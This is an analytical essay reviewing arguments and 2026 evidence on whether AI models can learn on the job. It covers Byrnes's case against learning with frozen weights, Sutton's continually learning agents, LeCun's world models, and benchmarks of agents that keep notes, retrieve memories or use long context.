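The strongest reason to hold the middle view and still expect transformative AI soon is that AI might do the research. In his August interview, Greenblatt expected companies to have fully automated AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. He expected AI to beat people at any job it is given by around 2033, though he thought it might surpass Patel's video editors at about the same time as AI researchers. If he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the later milestone within roughly a year. Median dates for the two milestones can be further apart than that when some scenarios involve a long delay.

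Greenblatt's route to learning on the job is close to Amodei's, but he expects it to take longer. Developers would train a model in a huge number of environments where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. The model could then learn the work in an unfamiliar chip factory through a scaled-up form of in-context learning, or something similar with a different mechanism. He already sees the beginnings of this in programming. He estimates that a current model can understand a large body of code within an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but that it stops improving well short of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Models from a year or two earlier might have matched what a person understands after a day. Patel objected that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would have no idea what to do. Greenblatt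 thought that most fields are shallower than they look, so a quick learner with time to practice and ask questions would do fairly well.

In December 2025 Patel dismissed the idea that automated researchers would supply the missing method. He found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would find what people had been seeking for most of a century. By November 2026 he had changed his mind. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, which earlier in the year he would have said was most of a decade away.

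Patel credits the change to three months of arguments and to what AI had done in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. Models have succeeded in mathematics mainly by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, without founding new fields. He thinks those strengths matter even more in AI research, because a company only needs to know whether a new training recipe works. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

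The results in mathematics weaken his old objection. A system can evidently make a discovery that eluded people for decades while lacking abilities that every child has, provided there is a way to check the answer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he proposes checks for learning too, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He still sees the same shortcomings in the models, writing that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the missing abilities to come with it. It is less clear how well his checks measure the ability to learn a job. A game produces a result within minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether somebody has learned the habits of the bookkeeper's client.

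Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions this step. METR's findings are about how fast AI is taking over AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt what comes after. They think general ability will require data from fields outside AI research, which automated researchers can't produce by working faster, and METR didn't measure anything relevant to that. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, is doubtful for another reason. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large training runs require. That will make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks good ideas will become more valuable as the engineering gets easier, and that Sutskever was just early in announcing an age of research.

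## The case that models with frozen weights are the wrong kind of learner

Some people think the basic design of today's models is at fault, so automated researchers might not fix the problem even if they could refine these models very quickly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training can't teach a network with frozen weights to go on learning as a person does. Rich Sutton wants agents whose weights never stop changing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks predicting text is the wrong way to learn about the physical world. These are arguments in principle, and if they are sound, larger models of the same design will have the same limits.

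### Copying a learner

Byrnes starts with a network that really does learn, the deep Q-network, which DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. It begins with random weights and estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the future score it can expect if it makes move *a* when the screen shows *s*. After each move, the training program computes an error:

*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the number of points the move just earned, *s*′ is the new screen, the maximum is over the possible next moves *a*′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After enough rounds the network plays well, even though nobody showed it examples of good play.

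Suppose a transformer trains on the record of a Q-network's first million rounds of the game Breakout. It learns to predict the player's next move, just as a language model learns to predict the next token. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by making whichever move it predicts. Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of using strategies it had never seen the Q-network try.

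An ideal imitator would find the learning process itself. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that would need unlimited computing power, starts with every possible program, gives a program of *n* bits an initial weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, and discards the programs that contradict the data. The Q-network together with its update rule is one of the possible programs, so the method would eventually find it and could run it forward indefinitely. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. The closest match in that set may fit the record well without containing the learning process.

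The argument assumes that to keep improving as the Q-network does, the copy must in effect carry out millions of updates, each building on the last. It also assumes that a frozen transformer can't do this in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it and change real weights, which means no longer relying on imitation.

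Critics mostly attack the second premise. A network with a very large internal state could in theory store another network's weights there and update them as it runs. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that training would ever produce such a network, or that anyone could afford to run it. The first premise is also open to question, because a copy could improve by a method that needs less computation, without reproducing the original algorithm.

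Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the histories of agents learning simple tasks by trial and error, and reported that the frozen transformers then improved at new tasks on their own. Byrnes considers this line of research misleading. In the examples he examined, either the new tasks closely resembled the old ones or the transformer never clearly did better than the agent it was trained on. If you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss and then do it in two, you have probably learned your friend's solution, which doesn't make you better at finding solutions. He suggests ending the training histories while the agent is still improving, to see whether the transformer improves further.

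One critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 plays, and found that it was still learning successfully at play 100. So a network can learn a learning rule by imitation and apply it for longer than it was trained to. But that rule only requires keeping a few running averages, which is much simpler than learning a profession.

### A new science in the context window

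Byrnes also distinguishes keeping information, such as the closing date of the bookkeeper's client, from building new knowledge. A 15-year-old who spends twenty years becoming an expert in a field develops new ways of thinking about it, and Byrnes says no set of notes could have replaced those years. He also says no text in GPT-2's context window could turn it into GPT-5.

He proposes putting a giant textbook on a field of science unlike anything in a model's training data into its context window, then asking the model to criticize the field and extend it. He is sure the model would fail. Someone could run a version of this test by training a model on text without any linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then giving it the textbooks. To understand eigenvectors, a reader has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. A student works through these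 ideas over several weeks, and her brain changes as she learns, so a page she couldn't follow in the first week is easy in the fourth. The model would read every page with the same weights.

One reply is that the model can take notes too. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and build on that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would reward models for writing useful explanations and noticing when they have misunderstood something. Byrnes answers that such an explanation would only add to the textbooks, which already contain good ones. If no text can make eigenvectors clear to a network that has never encountered the underlying concepts, the model can't write one that does.

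Apparently nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are guessing. Byrnes cites indirect evidence, including the billions of dollars companies spend on training data each year and models' trouble with unusual private code. But companies would also buy data if it were the cheapest way to teach a model something it could have learned in context. The results in mathematics fit his view better than one might expect, since models have solved famous problems mainly by persistence and by connecting existing ideas. As evidence against his view, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games within a session. This shows that a frozen model can learn something new from its context, though a game with a few rules requires a much shorter chain of new concepts than linear algebra.

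Byrnes says readers should not conclude from this argument that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how far today's leading models still depend on imitation, given the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and whether somebody could build a system that keeps retraining a language model. In discussion he went further, saying he believes reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either. That is a stronger claim than the Breakout example supports by itself.

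### What the theorems say

A mathematical result from 2022 gives some support to in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer can carry out gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, entirely in its activations. Suppose the context holds *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), and the task is to find a matrix *W* for which *Wx* is close to *y*. If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, produces

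*W* = (η/*N*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*ᵀ

The prediction for a new input *x* is then (η/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *x*). An attention layer also compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier values according to how well the inputs match. With suitable weights, it computes exactly this sum, and further layers can carry out further steps.

The proof assumes a linear problem and a simplified attention layer, without the normalization that language models use. It also allows only about one step per layer, so a model with a hundred layers could take about a hundred steps, while the Q-network needed a million. Byrnes, who cites this result, thinks future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, when people have hardly any time to learn, but not what they could do in a century.

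The limit on consecutive steps doesn't depend on the kind of problem. When a transformer produces a token, information passes through its layers from bottom to top. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one such pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. They assume a fixed number of layers and arithmetic whose precision grows only slowly as the input gets longer. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time, as complexity theorists generally assume, there are long calculations that no transformer can do in one pass, whatever its weights.

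However, a reasoning model writes many tokens before it answers and reads each one back in. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens, it can take up to about *L* × *T* steps in a row. Under some technical assumptions about the attention mechanism, Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can solve any problem in that larger class if the number of intermediate steps it may write grows as some fixed power of the input's length. Training a network is a problem of this kind, so these theorems do not rule out a frozen model simulating a learner in the tokens it writes.

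The theorems don't make simulating weight updates practical, either. Any computation with more sequential steps than the model has layers has to pass through the written tokens, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Updating billions of simulated weights this way would be extremely slow. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them. So Byrnes's conclusion is best read as a claim about the time and computation required, and about what training finds. Both could change as models get better at writing text for their own use.

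*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that in-context learning does count as learning mathematically, then measures how well it works after accounting for memorization, pretraining and the phrasing of prompts. Models did learn from examples in the context, but they generalized only to a limited extent to unseen tasks, and their accuracy varied on tasks that were formally similar. De Wynter attributes this to the models picking up regularities in the prompt, which makes them sensitive to changes in the kind of data. This supports the weaker claim that learning in context is less dependable than training, but leaves open whether better training could fix the problem.

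### Sutton's agents

Sutton reaches a similar conclusion without a thought experiment about imitation. He told Sequoia Capital that he finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because all learning is continual. In the same interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed explained why they founded Oak Lab, a company, to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run.

The argument starts from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent's picture of the world must therefore be a rough approximation. It can be good for the part of the world the agent is in, but it has to change when the agent moves or its surroundings change.

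This is a good argument that a model has to adapt after release, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can stay in its context. To explain why he wants the weights to change too, he describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn it by watching their feet. A brain can evidently rebuild a basic skill after something that was true for twenty years stops being true. A robot with a worn motor may need to do that. An accounting assistant that takes on a new client usually doesn't, because accounting works the same way as before.

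Sutton and Javed also think that an agent has to learn from its own experience. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the program that generates it describes a tiny world compared with the real one. Javed imagines a drone that finds its way by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what good data looked like before anyone could make synthetic data for it, so human expertise would remain the bottleneck. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He would rather have the agent build and correct its own simulator.

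Javed asked who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. A recent experiment suggests that the model could generate some of it. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself. The model then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal-use test that the company had kept out of training. A terminal is an easy place to explore, since every command gets an immediate response and mistakes do little harm. Still, the result is a step toward what Sutton wants, even though it came from the kind of research he thinks has lost its way.

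The disagreement with the AI companies is narrower than Sutton's rhetoric suggests. Models already learn from their own attempts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Javed doesn't object to pretraining or further training before release, and says his only big disagreement is that developers don't let the model learn after release. Sutton estimates that language models amount to "like 20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence, but this is an impression, and nobody has measured it.

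Sutton's more specific claims are easier to check, and some are too strong. He said nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this years ago for chess and Go, without being told the rules. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to abstract concepts that the system discovers for itself, which is much harder to refute. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton also argues that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. But language models have made major discoveries in mathematics when something else checked their outputs.

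What Oak Lab is building follows a design called OaK, which Sutton presented in 2025. As Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes it, every part of the agent learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent forms new abstractions in a repeating five-step cycle:

1. It constructs a new feature of its experience, such as being next to a door.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
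3. It learns a way of behaving that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns to predict what that behavior leads to.
5. It uses the prediction in planning.

Javed says elite athletes have private names for very specific movements, and he wants agents that come up with such concepts on their own.

The goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible on current hardware, because storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if computing becomes twice as efficient every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that ran on 2,000 watts today would need about 20 by then. He says that so far they have a vision and "inklings" of how to carry out the steps.

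Oak Lab's learning methods can't simply update an existing language model. Javed says that somebody would have to train a new foundation model with them from the start, because the network learns how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks puts off large companies with products to sell. Even if the approach is right, it would need several years to catch up with language models, and those are improving too. (Sutton's proposed cure for catastrophic forgetting is a separate matter, and could work even if the rest of his program fails.)

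### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun objects mainly to what models learn, and only secondarily to when they stop learning. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a conference talk in which he explained why he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which predict how a situation will develop, including what will happen if the system acts. His company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

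AMI Labs argues that real intelligence starts in the world, not in language. Generative models learn language well because the next token is one of a limited number of choices. Video and other sensor data are continuous and noisy, and much of their content is unpredictable. A model trained to predict the movement of every leaf on a windy day wastes capacity on detail that doesn't matter. AMI therefore trains models to predict an abstract description of what comes next that leaves out the unpredictable parts.

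LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for two related inputs, such as two views of one scene. The encoder could achieve this trivially by giving every input the same list, so the training objective has a second part that prevents this collapse. Getting this to work has been difficult. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls these systems notoriously fragile but says LeWorldModel, a paper from LeCun's team, might change that.

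The best evidence on whether text prediction can produce knowledge of the world comes partly from LeCun, and it weakens the "dead end" claim. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, will represent the world in the same way, apart from a rotation of the coordinates, if their training pairs connect the same underlying situations. The theorem assumes an idealized world with finitely many states, inputs that each determine their state completely, and perfect training with an essentially unique best solution. It doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions, which AMI needs for planning.

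Next-token prediction is a poor special case of the same method. It trains on the beginning and continuation of one document, which share a writer's choice of words as well as a subject, whereas two independent descriptions of a scene share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun tested the difference by checking whether text models and an image model group the same things together. For each of 1,024 image-text pairs, they compared the text's ten nearest neighbors in a text model with the image's ten nearest neighbors in the image model. Their text JEPA, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184, meaning that about 1.8 of the ten neighbors matched on average. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. When both methods were trained on the same text, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the level that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

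So language models represent the world partly as vision models do, and the similarity increases as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction "remarkably inefficient" for this purpose, which doesn't mean that it can't work. Their winning model was also given only text. Images determined which descriptions belonged together, but the experiment suggests that the training method matters at least as much as whether a model is given images. None of these results measure how well a model predicts physical events, such as a glass falling or a wheel slipping.

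LeCun's premise that generative models fail outside language, including on sensor data, also looks much weaker than it did. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a generative model, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes, that improves with more computing power. It reconstructs real scenes from photographs better than the leading specialized systems. The model could still be worse than a JEPA at planning a robot's movements.

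AMI had shown little by late 2026. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. FutureSearch found no announced products or models when it assessed whether AMI would beat leading language models at anything by the end of 2027. It reports that the company's leaders expect it to take about five years to have something to sell. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, describes world models and language models as complementary, a much milder position than LeCun's.

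A world model can have frozen weights too, so LeCun's approach doesn't remove the problem that worries Byrnes and Sutton. He has started to work on it, though. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method that Ying Wang developed with LeCun and two others. It lets a world model respond to surprises while it plans. If an object weighs less than predicted, for example, the model doesn't have to rely entirely on what it learned before deployment. Another of LeCun's well-known objections to language models, that small errors accumulate over a long answer, concerns reliability more than learning.

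### The model and the system around it

Byrnes's argument applies most directly to a model whose weights and software stay fixed while its context grows. People rarely use a model that way for long. The bookkeeper's assistant, for example, may have a database of notes, and its developer replaces the model every few months.

Notes keep information, but Byrnes argues that they can't supply understanding. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of facts from a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The man couldn't use a fact about pulsed lasers without years of study. A language model working in an existing field is more like a trained engineer with a good reference library, but it would be in the man's position if it faced a science that nobody has invented yet.

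The argument doesn't apply to retraining, because retraining changes the weights. ChatGPT, viewed as one system over several years, has learned from its mistakes, in the sense that users complained, developers adjusted the training, and later models behaved differently. One reader, who accepts Byrnes's point that learning in context has practical limits, suggests a more deliberate version. A model would gather experience in a context of ten million tokens, about what a talkative teacher says in a year, and the developer would add the successful results to the data for a new training run, which would take three or four months. Javed points out that the coding company Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from use, and he counts that as continual learning. But he objects that it pools data from many users, while he wants to teach his own copy something specific.

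Byrnes agrees that such a loop would be a real learning algorithm. He separately predicts that a closed group of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. He has given less argument for this than for the claim about frozen models. When someone cited a system that had made progress in mathematics, he replied that it relied on a proof checker for feedback on what was right, and that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. Induction Labs' experiment doesn't refute him, since exploring a terminal may only improve skills that use familiar concepts. But a company's models are not a closed group, because they get corrections from users, test results from software and measurements from laboratories, all of which can go into the next round of training.

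It is also unclear how much new knowledge transformative AI would need to build. Developing a century's worth of new sciences would require a great deal, and if Byrnes is right, frozen models won't produce it, however long their context. Automating AI research may require much less, because the models' training data already contains well-developed concepts from statistics, optimization and the engineering of large networks. If so, a frozen model could help design a learner whose weights aren't frozen.

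## Whether notes, retrieval and long context can replace learning

For now, a released model can keep what it learns only as text outside its weights. Byrnes doubts that any text can replace years of study, while Amodei thinks the context window may be enough for most jobs. Researchers spent much of 2026 measuring how much agents improve from such text.

### How an agent carries a lesson forward

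At the end of a task, the software prompts the agent to write down the information a fresh copy of the model would need. Short notes that always matter go into a file that loads at the start of every session. The bookkeeper's assistant might use this file to record that her client closes its books on the 25th and that last year's reports are in a certain folder. Longer write-ups go into a database. When a new task comes in, the agent searches the database and gets back the few entries that best match its query.

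A long task can outgrow the context window before it ends. Developers handle this with compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far, the software clears the window, and the model continues from the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a web-research test in which Mythos 5 could use ten million tokens per question, ten times its window. It compacted its history whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens and scored 88%. But summaries lose information. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules the agent was supposed to follow.

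The hard part of keeping notes is deciding what to write. The model has to separate what it has just learned from what is already in its weights, then predict how a later copy will interpret the note. Early memory features saved a lot of trivia, and models brought up irrelevant old notes. Developers could train models to write and use notes better with the reinforcement learning they already use. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would attempt another task with those notes in its context. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Sometimes giving the second copy an unrelated task would teach the model to ignore irrelevant notes.

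Notes that an agent loads for every task eventually fill its context window. Suppose an agent has a window of one million tokens, uses 500,000 for each task, does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each one. At 10,000 tokens a day, the notes fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. That rate is very high, since few employees memorize several thousand words of new material every working day. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day and kept the details in searchable files would take 500 days to run out of space. Long before then, the developer would probably have released a new model, which could inherit the notes and condense them.

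So in most office jobs, an agent is unlikely to run out of room in its context window. But the calculation assumes that a model works as well with a nearly full window as with an empty one, and that the lessons can be written down in notes.

### What it costs to keep everything in context

An agent could avoid choosing what to write down by keeping its whole history in the window. Patel, in his mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated what that costs. His example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. As the model reads, it saves two lists of numbers for every token at each of its 80 layers, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new word. With 8 sets of 128 numbers in each list, and 2 bytes per number, the storage per token is

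80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes.

Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and each weight takes up 16 bits. Spread over the training text, the weights therefore hold

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The model uses about 35 million times as much storage per token of context as per token of training data. Patel thinks this is why models can learn from a single example in context but need vast numbers of them in training.

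The comparison is most useful for showing how much memory long context needs. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the weights. Six months on a job, estimated earlier at 26 million tokens, would need about 8.5 terabytes of fast memory. All customers can share one copy of the weights, but each needs separate memory for their own history. Newer designs use less memory per token, and Patel himself doesn't think network design is the main obstacle.

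The model computes those 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights, and it could compute them again if only the text were stored, which takes a few bytes per token. The ratio therefore does not show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context as from one in training. Similarly, 0.075 bits does not measure the value of a training token. Much of the training text repeats the same facts and patterns, and a network that has to fit 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights must keep what they have in common. Patel regards this compression as an advantage because it helps people and models generalize.

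Written notes avoid most of the demand on fast memory, since a note in a database takes up space there only when the agent loads it. But the agent loses whatever it did not write down.

### What gets worse as the window fills

Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. A test called GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between randomly named points. The model must name either the points that link directly to a given point or every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. The score combines the share of the correct points that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

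When the network grew from 256,000 tokens to a million, Mythos 5's score on the multi-step search fell from 91.1 to 79.4, according to Anthropic. Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 73.7 to 45.4. On the direct links, Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points, against 16 for Opus 4.8 and about 32 for GPT-5.5. The loss depends heavily on the model, which fits Amodei's explanation that companies train models on shorter contexts than they later serve. If he is right, training on longer contexts should fix much of the problem. But GraphWalks tests only whether a model can find and connect facts in a long text, and a model could do this perfectly and still be unable to learn a job from six months of records.

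Patel draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Amodei's explanation. If skills from short contexts don't carry over to long ones, he asks, why should training on office tasks prepare an agent to build a business from scratch? He may be inferring too much. A very long context is outside the network's training in a narrow technical sense, so poor performance there is weak evidence about how well skills transfer between subjects.

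A separate weakness concerns learning from many examples. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on a task for which the best possible method is known. Each prompt lists points on a hidden curve, with some random error added, and the transformer has to predict the height of the curve at a new position. The curve is a sum of sine and cosine waves at up to ten frequencies, and the transformer isn't told how many. The best method works out the answer for each possible number of frequencies and weights the answers by how probable each number is, given the points so far. For any target error *r*, Joo and Klabjan compare the number of examples each method needs:

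*R*(*r*) = *N*(transformer, *r*) / *N*(best method, *r*)

For loose targets the ratio was close to 1, so the transformers learned almost as efficiently as possible. For strict targets they often needed 1.5 times as many examples as the best method. Their predictions kept improving, but each further example helped them less than it would have helped that method.

Joo and Klabjan also prove that in-context learning can avoid this loss only under strict conditions, one of which is that its error is only negligibly above the best possible error. A small excess matters little while the best method still makes large errors, but it matters a lot once that method is nearly perfect. They conclude that more data and larger models are unlikely to remove the problem. Their experiment can't establish this for large language models, and part of the loss may come from the mismatch Amodei described, since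 they trained on 50 examples per prompt and tested on up to 100. Needing 50% more examples is also a small penalty compared with the amount of data needed to teach a model by updating its weights.

### Whether agents with notes get better at their work

Recall tests such as LongMemEval don't measure whether an agent improves. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that stronger evidence comes from giving an agent feedback on its work and checking whether its later work improves.

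Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a memory system, did this with 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Another language model played the customer. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should. Each agent went through the full set of tasks four times, attempting every task once before repeating any.

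One version of the agent kept no notes. A second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that." A third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The main model was Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and also gave each model the notes the other had written from corrections.

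| Agent | Success, averaged over four attempts | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | |
| Mistral Large, notes from success or failure | 10.3% | 88% |
| Mistral Large, notes from corrections | 17.0% | 65% |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet 5's notes | 28.9% | |
| Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | |
| Sonnet 5, notes from corrections | 39.7% | 83% |
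| Sonnet 5, reading Mistral Large's notes | 31.4% | |

On the first attempt, Mistral Large did about equally well in all three versions, with 6, 5 and 9 successes out of 97. By the fourth attempt, it reached 14 when told only whether it had succeeded and 23 when given corrections. With corrections, Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes to 48. Corrections let Mistral Large solve 22 tasks that it never solved without notes, but it repeated those successes less reliably than the agent that had to find its own solutions. This is probably because an agent can usually repeat what it worked out itself but may misapply a rule it was given.

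Tablan and colleagues deny that the notes simply store the answers. The simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognize when a rule applies, and the rules also helped a different model. But the agents learned how to handle particular cases, and there is no sign in the results that they became better at banking in general. By the last tasks of the first round, the notes already held lessons from most of the others, yet the agents did no better on that round than agents without notes. The researchers think the tasks may have too little in common for lessons to carry over.

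The experiment resembles the bookkeeper's problem with the closing date, since the same task recurs and one correction can fix it. Real corrections are less dependable than the experiment's feedback, which was always right and came immediately.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lessons from one problem help with the next. It has six sequences of related problems, and specialists checked that remembering the early ones should help with the later ones. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can run up to 15 trial queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. The database has quirks to discover, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes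 wrong.

To separate learning from general ability, the researchers make the kind of comparison that Lorica recommends, between an agent with its history and the same agent with its memory wiped after every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history delivers:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, on a scale that ends at 1, has a gain of 25%. That is about what the best systems achieved. The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, showed these average gains in late November 2026:

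| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole history in the context window | 24% | 19% | 4% |
| A notepad that it rewrites as it works | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| Short memories that software extracts and retrieves (Mem0) | | 22% | |
| A playbook that it updates after each problem (ACE) | | 8% | |
| The history kept by a coding agent, with compaction | 24% | 12% | |

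Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. The two highest overall scores support this, but GPT-5.4 gained slightly more with Mem0 than with its whole history in context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad. The margin of error in the researchers' runs was between 3 and 10 points for most systems, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The clearest failure was the playbook, which produced less than half the gain of GPT-5.4's plain history and cost more than three times as much.

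The transcripts show agents handling feedback badly. In Snorkel AI's August talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa described an agent forecasting bed frame sales in New York. It guessed too high, then too low, and then went back to its first number instead of trying something in between. Another agent dismissed useful patient data because it wrongly decided that they came from a different kind of study. Both agents misjudged evidence already in their context, so more storage would not have prevented these errors.

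The benchmark has no human scores yet, so we don't know how far a gain of 24% falls short of a person's. The newest models on its leaderboard are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all well behind the models of late 2026. General ability may matter less here than on most tests, since Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The sequences are also short, from 12 to 120 problems, whereas an employee handles thousands.

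For longer stretches of work, there is evidence from *EdgeBench* (2026), in which ByteDance's research group Seed let agents work on 134 realistic tasks for 12 hours each. Average performance after *t* hours followed this curve almost exactly:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

Here *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time to get halfway there, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 55 points and the halfway time about 50 minutes. The formula gives about 30 points after one hour and 51 after twelve, and another twelve hours would add only about 2. People also improve more slowly as they practice, and the ceiling is an estimate from only half a day of work, so we can't tell from the curve what an agent would gain from a year of experience.

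### Which changes notes can't keep up with

Unlike these experiments, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared notes with training on the same experience, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It put eight methods through the same stages, then tested each on earlier and later material. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions, four change its weights, and two compress what it has read into a form that is not ordinary text.

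Rewriting the instructions with a method called GEPA worked fastest. When the model studied tool use, then finance, then biology, GEPA greatly raised its finance score, but most of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation, which changes the model's weights, ended at or above the starting score in all three subjects. GEPA was also the best at picking up facts that had changed on Wikipedia, though the model then got more of the unchanged facts wrong. Self-distillation was worse at picking up the changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell by half. The compressed contexts did little damage but added few new abilities.

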